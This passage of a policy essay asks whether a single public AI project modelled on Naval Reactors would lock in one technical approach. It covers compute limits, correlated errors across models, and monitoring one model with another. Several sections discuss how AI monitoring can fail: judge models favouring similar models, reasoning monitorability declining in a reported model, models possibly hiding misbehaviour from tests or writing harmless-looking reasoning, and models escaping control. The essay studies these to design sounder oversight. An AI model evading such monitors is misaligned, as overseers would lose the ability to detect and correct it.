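A government-led American project could go further under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct scarce supplies and require companies to accept defense contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might use it to give the project so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute whether the act allows this.

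How much freedom this leaves outsiders depends on where the government sets the limit. The table compares two proposed limits with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and with the largest training run that Belfield thinks possible by 2030.

| Training run or limit | FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Most allowed outside MAGIC (2023 proposal) | 10²⁴ | One-twentieth |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Same |
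| Most allowed without approval under Forethought's 2026 proposal | 10²⁷ | 50 times |
| Possible largest run by 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10,000 times |

Under the MAGIC limit, the inventor of a new kind of AI could not test it even at GPT-4's scale without joining the consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit further as AI methods came to need less computing. Forethought's limit would allow much larger runs for now, though by 2030 it might be only one two-hundredth of the largest run. The project could change the limit as it learned more.

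### Four things an office could fix

**Model architecture** is the way a model arranges its calculations. Nearly all leading language models, which learn to predict text, use some form of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer relates each piece of text to other pieces, so it can use the whole passage when predicting what comes next.

An office could favor transformers through how it divided computing power, even if it never ordered anyone to use them. In experiments OpenAI published in 2020, a standard measure of a language model's prediction error fell by about 11 percent with every tenfold increase in computing. If the office gave transformers ten times as much computing as a rival design, the rival would have about 12 percent more error even if the two were equally good. The office could avoid mistaking this gap for a difference in quality by comparing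 the two at the same scale, but its largest and most impressive model would still be a transformer.

Approvals would add to the advantage. Belfield suggests that before a training run, a company might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. A company training a larger transformer could draw on years of experience with smaller ones, while the inventor of a new architecture would have little evidence to offer. The officials judging the case would probably have learned their jobs by working on transformers too.

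**The training method** determines what a model learns to do. Companies usually train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers or actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A company can change this method while keeping the same architecture.

Approval rules could favor one training method by accident. Checks before training and before release suit a company that trains a model once and leaves it unchanged. They work poorly for a system that keeps learning from its users, because it has no finished version to test. Forethought's proposal would also require checks that members' large training runs outside the project did not produce AI that could automate much of AI research. These checks are meant for safety, but a method that relied on AI to improve its own training would have trouble passing them.

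MAGIC would openly restrict the present method. Hausenloy and colleagues want to stop training today's large "black-box" models, whose internal workings nobody understands, and develop more predictable kinds. One of the alternatives they suggest is Cognitive Emulation, which tries to make AI reason in steps that people can follow. Conjecture, Miotti's employer, was developing it at the time. The MAGIC proposal shows that a central technical authority could favor whatever its founders believed in rather than the existing technology, as Naval Reactors might have done if the designers of the sodium breeder had run it.

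**The safety technique** is how developers try to make a model behave as they intend. Some use Constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticize its own answers against written principles. Others study the numbers inside the model to learn how it reaches its answers, or use a second model to monitor the first for dangerous behavior.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each safety approach its own team because nobody knows which will succeed. Rickover proposed the same kind of parallel development for coolants in 1948. The teams could later merge if one direction looked especially promising, but a rushed project might merge them too soon. Once the office required a particular technique for approval, contractors would also have little reason to spend money on the others.

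Training the staff together could also fix one approach. Westinghouse, General Electric, shipyards and Naval Reactors all sent engineers to a reactor school at Oak Ridge, which produced about a hundred graduates a year, according to ChinaTalk's *Rickover’s Lessons*. A similar school for AI safety would quickly spread good methods, but it could also leave the contractors and the officials who check them with the same blind spots.

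The tests that define success would probably have the most influence, because they would help decide which architectures, training methods and safety techniques survived. An office that judged every model by how well it answered written questions could not score a model that predicted video. Contractors would learn to build whatever did well on the official tests.

AI companies now set many of their own rules. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's safety framework called for tests each time a model's effective computing power (which also counts improvements in efficiency) doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it rose sixfold. During a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would have to test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. A central office would probably replace these rules with one of its own. Companies could then no longer choose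 an easy rule, but if the official interval were too long, every contractor could miss the same danger.

### The case that lock-in would follow

With a public project, an inventor would have fewer people to persuade, but a refusal would matter more. Suppose each of ten funders independently has a 10 percent chance of supporting an unusual idea. The chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If a single office is equally open to unusual ideas, the chance is 10 percent. Real investors often copy one another, so the true difference is smaller, but an inventor turned down by one can still try the next.

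Forethought's voting rules could also keep the first contractor in place. Choosing a company would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could block a decision alone, and so could any four of the nine founding countries together. If replacing a company required the same majorities, a minority could keep a contractor that most members wanted to drop. A fixed-term contract would help, because renewing it might also require those majorities.

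The advantages of the existing approach would also grow with use, as they did with water-cooled reactors. The contractor would gain experience, the office would refine its tests to suit the contractor's models, and new staff would learn from both. The project would own the models and keep them secret, so outsiders could learn little from its failures. Hausenloy and colleagues want researchers to work in separate groups and the most sensitive systems kept off outside networks. These rules would make theft harder, but outsiders would also be less able to notice that a rejected idea deserved a second look.

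Forethought warned in a 2024 paper that a single project would leave fewer experts outside it with the knowledge and incentive to expose malpractice. Exposing honest mistakes would require the same people. Admirals Mumma and Burke had a similar worry in the 1950s, when they wanted a second opinion on gas cooling but had only Rickover's staff to check it.

Hausenloy and colleagues favor centralization, but they concede that safety research would probably progress faster with a variety of approaches and research groups. They offer an alternative version of MAGIC with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. This would preserve more variety, but they note that it would be harder to control and secure.

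### The case that it would not

AI companies have already converged on a similar approach without any authority telling them to. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek all built language models on the transformer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek published a similar method four months later, and the other companies soon had reasoning models too.

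The companies had good reasons to copy one another. Researchers read the same papers and move between companies, and a proven method is a safer investment than a new one. Most AI companies also buy chips that are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. Arthur's model of increasing returns describes this market fairly well, because each improvement in the chips and software makes the next transformer more attractive. If the choice of architecture is already locked in, a public office would have less variety to eliminate.

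However, the companies still disagree about many things, including how often to test their models. They can also change direction without anyone's permission. In the 1950s, Westinghouse and General Electric might also have settled on water without Rickover, but neither could then have built a sodium-cooled submarine on its own. An AI company can still build a different kind of model if it can raise the money.

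Returning to abandoned software is also much cheaper than returning to an abandoned reactor. After the Navy cut up the Seawolf's spare core and removed the prototype, replacing them would have taken years and a great deal of money. An AI project can keep a copy of a model and its code for the price of storage. The same data center can train a transformer one month and a different architecture the next, whereas each kind of reactor needs its own prototype.

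This advantage shrinks as models grow. Belfield expects the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions. Small experiments are cheap, but they may not reveal problems that appear only in large models, much as the Alfa class's steam generators passed a small-scale test and failed at full size. The people who understood an abandoned approach may also have left by the time anyone wants to try it again. The project would still have the files but might have to train a new team to use them.

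A public office could even increase variety by paying for research that companies neglect. Investors want a product they can sell, but a government can pay for a safety method that mainly benefits people other than its developer. The office could, for example, reserve a tenth of its computing power for approaches that differ from the main one. If the main approach failed, the project would already have people who understood an alternative.

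Forethought's 2024 paper suggests another way to preserve some competition. A central project could build the underlying model and let many companies adapt it and sell their own versions. Buyers would have more choice, but every version would be built on the same model. This resembles the American submarine fleet after the 1950s, in which different classes used the same kind of reactor.

### Two programs that disagree with the main approach

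Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both think the leading AI companies are taking the wrong approach. Their programs show which kinds of alternatives get support now and how a central technical authority might change that.

LeCun argues that predicting text does not teach a machine enough about how the physical world works. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture, hides part of an image or video and trains a model to predict an abstract summary of the missing part. Because the model does not have to predict every leaf or ripple, it can capture what matters, such as where an object is moving. To plan an action, it predicts the results of several possible movements and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

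In June 2025 LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could control a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data. Meta reported that it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully 65 to 80 percent of the time. The result shows that an approach other than language models can work on a narrow task, but it is little evidence of whether that approach could replace them.

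LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, when the company was putting much of its effort into language models. He founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion. That month, he and several colleagues described a much smaller model that learned to predict the results of actions in simple simulated worlds. They could train it on one chip in a few hours. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do at most about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in ten hours, so the training was about 25,000 times below even the MAGIC limit.

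Bengio is more concerned about AI that pursues goals of its own. In February 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The Scientist AI could also estimate the chance that another AI agent's planned action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

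The 2025 paper described a design and a research plan rather than a working system. That June, Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the design, with about $30 million from donors.

LeCun's company raised about thirty-four times as much as LawZero started with. The sums are not strictly comparable, since one funded a commercial company and the other the start of a charity. But the difference fits what one would expect, since investors can hope to profit from better robots, while a system that mainly prevents harm is harder to sell.

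LeCun would probably have more to lose from a single public project. He could keep running small experiments under almost any limit on computing, but he would need the office's approval to test his approach at the largest scale. He has spent years telling language model builders that they are mistaken, and some of them would probably advise the office. Today he can go ahead without their support if investors believe him.

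Bengio might gain from a central technical authority. An office with a duty to improve safety could give him far more computing power than donors have, and let him test his safeguard on the most advanced models. But it could decide that some other safety technique was good enough and leave him with less access than before. Whether his program did better would depend on what the office had to pay for and whether it gave credit, in its tests, to a system that never acts.

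These cases suggest that a public office would not necessarily reduce the number of approaches, but a ban on outside training probably would. A government could fund neglected research without forbidding anyone else to work on AI. If it also imposed a ban for safety, it could preserve some choice by banning only training above a high computing limit and guaranteeing rival approaches a share of the office's computing. That share would need protection from the office itself, which would be tempted to take it back whenever its main program fell behind.

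### Where the naval comparison fails

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The comparison with Naval Reactors has at least one serious weakness. Rickover's office knew that a submarine reactor had to fit inside a hull, drive the ship at a given speed, protect the crew from radiation and keep working for months. Engineers could measure all of these things, and the leaks in the Seawolf's superheaters were a clear failure.

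AI has no such agreed purpose. One customer wants help with writing, another wants a robot, and a government may want a weapon or a cure for a disease. The best architecture for one of these may be poor for another. The Navy could settle on one type of reactor because its submarines all needed much the same thing from it, but an AI office that settled on one kind of model would be choosing for thousands of different uses.

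There is also no settled test of whether an advanced AI is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the science of evaluating models "still nascent" and says a government project would need a large research effort to set proper limits. She quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to build "provably safe" models, but concede there is little practical evidence yet for the safer architectures they have in mind.

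This makes it harder to fairly end a competition between two approaches. In 1956 Rickover could compare one plant that leaked with another that had been at sea for more than a year. An AI office might have to choose between a model that passed every available test and a rival whose supporters said the tests measured the wrong thing. If the office had written the tests, it would also be judging its own work.

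AI contractors would also differ from Rickover's. Westinghouse and General Electric built naval reactors in government-owned laboratories, with government fuel, for one customer. AI companies own their models, sell them to the public, and know more about building them than any government does. Rickover faced a similar gap in knowledge in 1948 and closed it by training his own engineers for years. An AI office would have to do the same while competing for staff with the companies it supervised. Until it succeeded, it might simply approve whatever approach the contractors had chosen.

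## Would a single approach to AI be safer or more dangerous?

If an AI office settled on one approach, every contractor would use much the same architecture, training method and safety technique. This would make some kinds of harm less likely and others more likely.

### The case for safety

A single design would be easier to understand. If a country has 300 people who can find dangerous faults in an advanced model, all 300 could study one design, instead of 100 studying each of three. Their knowledge would also stay useful for longer if the office changed the design slowly. Researchers who need a year to understand a design would never catch up if companies released a new one every six months.

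Contractors could also learn from one another's failures. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a record of failures at American nuclear power stations for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, including common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several systems together because they share a design or component. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 32.8 of these events a year from 1997 to 2001 and 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. It does not show how much of the drop came from sharing information, and better maintenance may explain some of it. The power stations also have many owners and two main types of reactor, so companies can share records of their failures without all using the same design.

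Competition can reward a company for skipping checks. If a proper test takes three months, a company that skips it can release its model first and win customers from a more careful rival. Both might prefer that everyone tested, but neither wants to be the only one waiting. A single national project would have no domestic rival, although it might still hurry to stay ahead of another country. A law that required every company to run the same test would remove much of the temptation to skip it, while letting companies keep different designs.

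This leaves the shortage of experts as the main reason to have only one design.

### The case for harm

Any fault in a single design would be present in every system that used it. If hospitals, banks and power companies all used the same model, an attacker who found a way to deceive it could attack all of them at once. Those organizations would also have no unaffected model to switch to.

If the office required every company to use the same mistaken safety technique, it might never discover the mistake, because it could not compare their accident rate with that of companies using a different technique. There might also be no outside expert able to contradict the office, as happened when Naval Reactors rejected the gas-cooled reactor.

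Concentrated power is dangerous even if the AI works perfectly. The people who controlled the only advanced model could use it to watch their opponents or stay in office, and a more reliable model would help them more. In 2024, this was Forethought's main objection to a single Western project. Developing several designs under one office would not remove the danger, because the same people would control them all.

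Researchers have studied a milder version of the problem, called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. The theory comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), summarizes that paper as showing that monoculture can hurt the firms in a hiring market. If the shared algorithm wrongly rejects a good applicant, every firm using it will overlook her.

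Kim and colleagues tested a related worry with real résumés and job descriptions. In their simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) would have gotten no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of them were probably unsuited to the job, so the models were right to agree, but the rest would have had nowhere else to apply.

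*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to total welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. A firm that misses a good applicant can usually hire another who is almost as good. This finding may not carry over to serious AI accidents, because the harm they cause might be harder to make up for.

### Two designs, each with a 5 percent chance of failure

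Both sides can be right because some kinds of harm require every design to fail, while others require only one. If each design has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure, a country that uses a single design has a 5 percent risk of harm.

If two designs each have an independent 5 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. Adding the second design therefore cuts the risk to a twentieth if harm requires both to fail, but nearly doubles it if one failure is enough.

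A hospital that can switch to a backup model is in trouble only if both models fail. Likewise, when one model monitors another, a dangerous action gets through only if the first attempts it and the second misses it. But if even one model helped a terrorist make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control, a second, safer model would not undo the damage.

If each design serves half the users, a second design does not change the average number of people affected. With one design, everybody is affected 5 percent of the time. With two, half are affected 9.5 percent of the time and everybody is affected 0.25 percent of the time. A society that can recover from a partial failure but not a complete one should prefer two designs.

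The 5 percent figure might also change with the number of designs, because an office with one design could concentrate its experts on it, while two designs would have to share them. If harm requires both designs to fail, two independent designs are still safer than one with a 5 percent chance of failure, as long as each has less than a 22 percent chance. If one failure is enough, each must have less than about a 2.5 percent chance. Dividing the experts is therefore acceptable when harm requires both designs to fail, but very dangerous when one failure is enough.

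### When two designs share a fault

Two designs are rarely independent. Reactor engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of a system's failures that come from a cause shared with its backup. If each system fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both fail separately. The chance that at least one fails is 2p minus their sum. In the table, p is 5 percent.

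| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both designs fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.25 percent | 9.75 percent |
| 7 percent | 0.57 percent | 9.43 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.70 percent | 9.30 percent |
| 40 percent | 2.09 percent | 7.91 percent |
| 100 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |

Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, says common-cause failures typically make up a tenth of all failures. At that rate, the second design reduces the risk of complete failure from 5 percent to 0.7 percent, rather than to the 0.25 percent expected if the designs failed independently. A third design would reduce it only to about 0.51 percent, and adding more could not bring it below the 0.5 percent that comes from shared causes.

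Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites reported β values of 7 to 40 percent for hardware. He doubts that β stays constant. Careful testing might remove the faults unique to each system but leave those they share, so β would rise as the systems became more reliable.

Systems can fail together even if they share no parts, because some conditions are hard on all of them. Littlewood gives the example of two emergency cooling pumps. If one has failed, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

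Suppose a design fails 1 percent of the time in easy conditions and 9 percent of the time in hard ones, and each kind of condition occurs half the time. Its average failure rate is 5 percent. Two such designs would fail together 0.25 percent of the time if their failures were independent, 0.41 percent if they struggled in the same conditions, and 0.09 percent if each struggled only where the other did well. Littlewood shows that deliberately using different methods can, in theory, make joint failures rarer than they would be if failures were independent.

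### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Nobody has measured β for the most serious AI failures, but several groups have compared models' errors on ordinary tasks. In one dataset used by Kim and colleagues, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen a wrong option at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

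Some of this agreement is unavoidable because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when from different companies.

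Shared errors limit the benefit of asking several models and taking the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer, but the others often outvoted it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

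*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. If the errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.78, averaging three forecasts reduces the error variance by only 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were independent. But correlations in forecasting errors overstate how similar the models are, because when an unlikely event happens, even good forecasters who worked separately will all be wrong in the same direction.

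Computer programs are a better test because the correct result does not depend on luck. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defense program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs and a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

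Most of the failures came from two of the program's fifteen geometric conditions. To find the smallest circle containing three points, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes too large. This mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' models and in different programming languages.

Combining the programs still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. One very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, so the gain came largely from outvoting it. A majority vote protects well against one bad model but not against a mistake that most models share.

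Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote captured only 24 percent of that gain. Using several models therefore helped, but much less than their number would suggest.

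Researchers disagree about whether better models share more errors. Kim and colleagues found that they do, based on identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, but they counted failures on the same software tests and left out problems that were too easy or too hard. They did find more overlap on extreme inputs, where a backup might matter most.

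*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes adapt the same base models, and use the same tests. A company's name is therefore weak evidence of whether its model is independent.

### When one model checks another

An office that supervised many contractors would probably use AI to check their models, since people could not read all the output. Kim and colleagues show that, without an answer key, a model acting as judge marks an answer correct if it would have given the same answer, even when both are wrong. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked down correct answers that differed from their own.

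Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this bias with nine judges and 39 other models. They first used the models' answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how similar each pair was, adjusting for accuracy since two good models will often agree because both are right. The judges then marked written answers to similar questions without seeing the correct answers.

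Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. These correlations do not prove that similarity caused the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

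Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's answers when the two made different mistakes. Across 130 models, more capable ones tended to make more similar mistakes. The paper's early analysis suggests that changing the architecture might not be enough to reverse this trend, so an office could fund a new architecture and still get the same kinds of mistakes.

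These results matter for safety because, when one model monitors another, both have to fail before harm occurs. An office that settled on one approach for its main models could still use a different one for the monitor, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI. The office should choose a monitor partly for how well it catches the main model's errors, not only for its score on the same tests.

### If reading the model's reasoning had been compulsory

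Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of dangerous behavior, usually with another model's help. Suppose an authority had made this the required safety technique in September 2025. The technique already had well-informed supporters. Gizmodo reports that a mid-2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, called it valuable but "fragile."

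The requirement would have looked wise for the first six months. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that 13 reasoning models could not reliably control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when testers told them to (Bishop, 2026, *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*). An authority reviewing its decision that spring would probably have renewed it.

Then, in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that reading a model's written reasoning was a less dependable way to detect misbehavior in the new GPT-6 Astra than in the previous model.

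If the authority had refused to approve Astra because the model did not suit the official technique, it might have blocked a safer model. OpenAI rated Astra as better behaved overall than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehavior. However, these are OpenAI's own results, and a model that is harder to monitor might also hide some misbehavior from the tests.

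It could instead have made an exception for Astra, but it might then have had little else to rely on, because after a year of the requirement contractors would have had less reason to develop other ways of checking models. OpenAI itself concluded that developers needed methods that did not depend on written reasoning.

Suppose reading an AI's reasoning misses 20 percent of dangerous actions, and a second, independent method also misses 20 percent. Together they miss 4 percent. If the first method starts missing half, the two together miss 10 percent, while a developer that relies on reading alone misses 50 percent.

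The example also gives some support to central control. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the prospect that competitors would copy and extend the new technique behind it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to help create an industry-wide standard. If a rule in 2025 had required reasoning to stay readable, OpenAI might have chosen a different design, and the safety technique might have remained dependable.

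However, a rule could require developers to keep reasoning readable without making reading it the only approved check, so they could also work on other techniques. The rule would still restrict how models are designed, and companies in other countries could ignore it. It might also encourage a company to train its models to write reasoning that looked harmless, so the authority would have to test whether the text still revealed what a model was doing.

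Regulators may already face a version of this choice. Some regulatory regimes depend on developers being able to observe what their models do, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### A second laboratory

The most direct remedy is to pay another laboratory to develop a rival approach. If the two laboratories split the existing computing evenly, their models might perform only slightly worse. According to a relationship that OpenAI measured in 2020, halving the computing raises a language model's prediction error by about 3.5 percent. Giving both laboratories the full amount would double the computing bill. Staffing the second laboratory without taking experts from the first would also be hard.

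A second laboratory could still copy the first. General Electric's laboratory, for example, eventually designed water-cooled naval reactors too. If both AI laboratories used the same data, hired from the same companies and had to pass the same tests, they would share many faults. The office would have to require a different method from the start, as Littlewood's analysis suggests, and let the second laboratory write some of its own tests. Otherwise a mistake in the office's instructions could mislead both.

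When a single failure is enough to cause harm, two laboratories could be worse than one, because each would have a dangerous model that might escape or be stolen. Both would need strong security, and the office might wait to build the largest version of the second design until it had evidence that the design was safe.

### A reserved budget

By the same relationship, setting aside a tenth of the computing for alternatives would raise the main model's prediction error much less, by only about 0.5 percent.

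However, the alternatives might get too little computing to show how good they are. If five projects shared the reserved tenth equally, each would have one forty-fifth as much computing as the main model, and even an equally good design would have about 21 percent more error. The office would have to allow for this when it judged them, and later give more computing to the best one.

The office could also spend the money on small variations of its favorite design and call them alternatives. A separate board could control the budget, but its members might be just as cautious. Letting several members each spend a share of the money without the others' agreement could limit the effect of their caution.

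### A full-scale test before cancellation

The office could promise not to cancel a serious alternative before trying it at full size. Sodium cooling got such a trial in the Seawolf, but gas cooling never did. Full-size trials can also reveal faults that don't appear in small tests.

This is probably the most expensive remedy. If a full-scale training run costs $5 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a better approach, that approach must be worth at least $50 billion more than the existing one to justify the test. The office could not afford a run like this for every idea, but it could follow Nelson's advice on parallel development and use cheaper tests to choose the few to test at full scale.

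A full-scale test can also be unfair to a new design, because engineers have had years to improve the main one. The office should therefore consider how quickly the new design is improving as well as which one is better now. It should wait for the results, which Rickover did not do with the Seawolf, and keep some of the people who understand the new design.

Some AI designs might be too dangerous to test at full size because a single failure during the test could cause irreversible harm. The office would then have to rely on smaller tests and accept that it might reject a good design.

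### Outside review

Reviewers cost far less than a laboratory. The main expenses are their salaries and the computing for their tests. Their reviews also cause delay, and they need access to secret models, which gives spies and thieves more people to target.

Suppose the office misses 10 percent of serious faults and a group of reviewers, working on their own, would also miss 10 percent. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of faults escape both. If 40 percent of their misses have a common cause, 4.4 percent escape both. Reviewers who trained in the same laboratories as the office's staff, or who use similar models, could easily share this many misses with the office. The office should choose reviewers with different training and let them design their own tests.

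The office would also have to answer its reviewers. The National Academy panel's advice to the Navy in 1962 had no effect. A better rule would require the office to publish its reply and would let reviewers ask a separate body to pay for a decisive test. If reviewers could block a decision outright, they might become a second authority with its own favorite approach.

### Published conditions for reopening a choice

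When the office chose an approach, it could publish the results that would lead it to reconsider. For example, it might require contractors to hide examples of dangerous behavior in a test and measure what share a reader of the model's reasoning caught. If the share fell below 90 percent in two tests in a row, the office would have to reconsider relying on that technique. Under such a rule, the decline in Astra's monitorability could have triggered a review even if the new model did well on other safety tests.

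Such a rule would be easy to write, but the office would have to pay for regular tests. Contractors might also hesitate to invest in an approach that the office could soon reopen to competition. A fixed interval between reviews, with an exception for serious safety problems, would give them some certainty.

The office could defeat the rule by setting conditions that nobody could meet. It might demand proof that an alternative worked at full size while refusing to pay for a full-size test. It could also change the conditions once a rival came close to meeting them. An outside body should therefore set the conditions, run the test and decide whether the result meets them. Alternatives would also need funding before the review began, because reopening the choice would achieve little if nobody had developed one.
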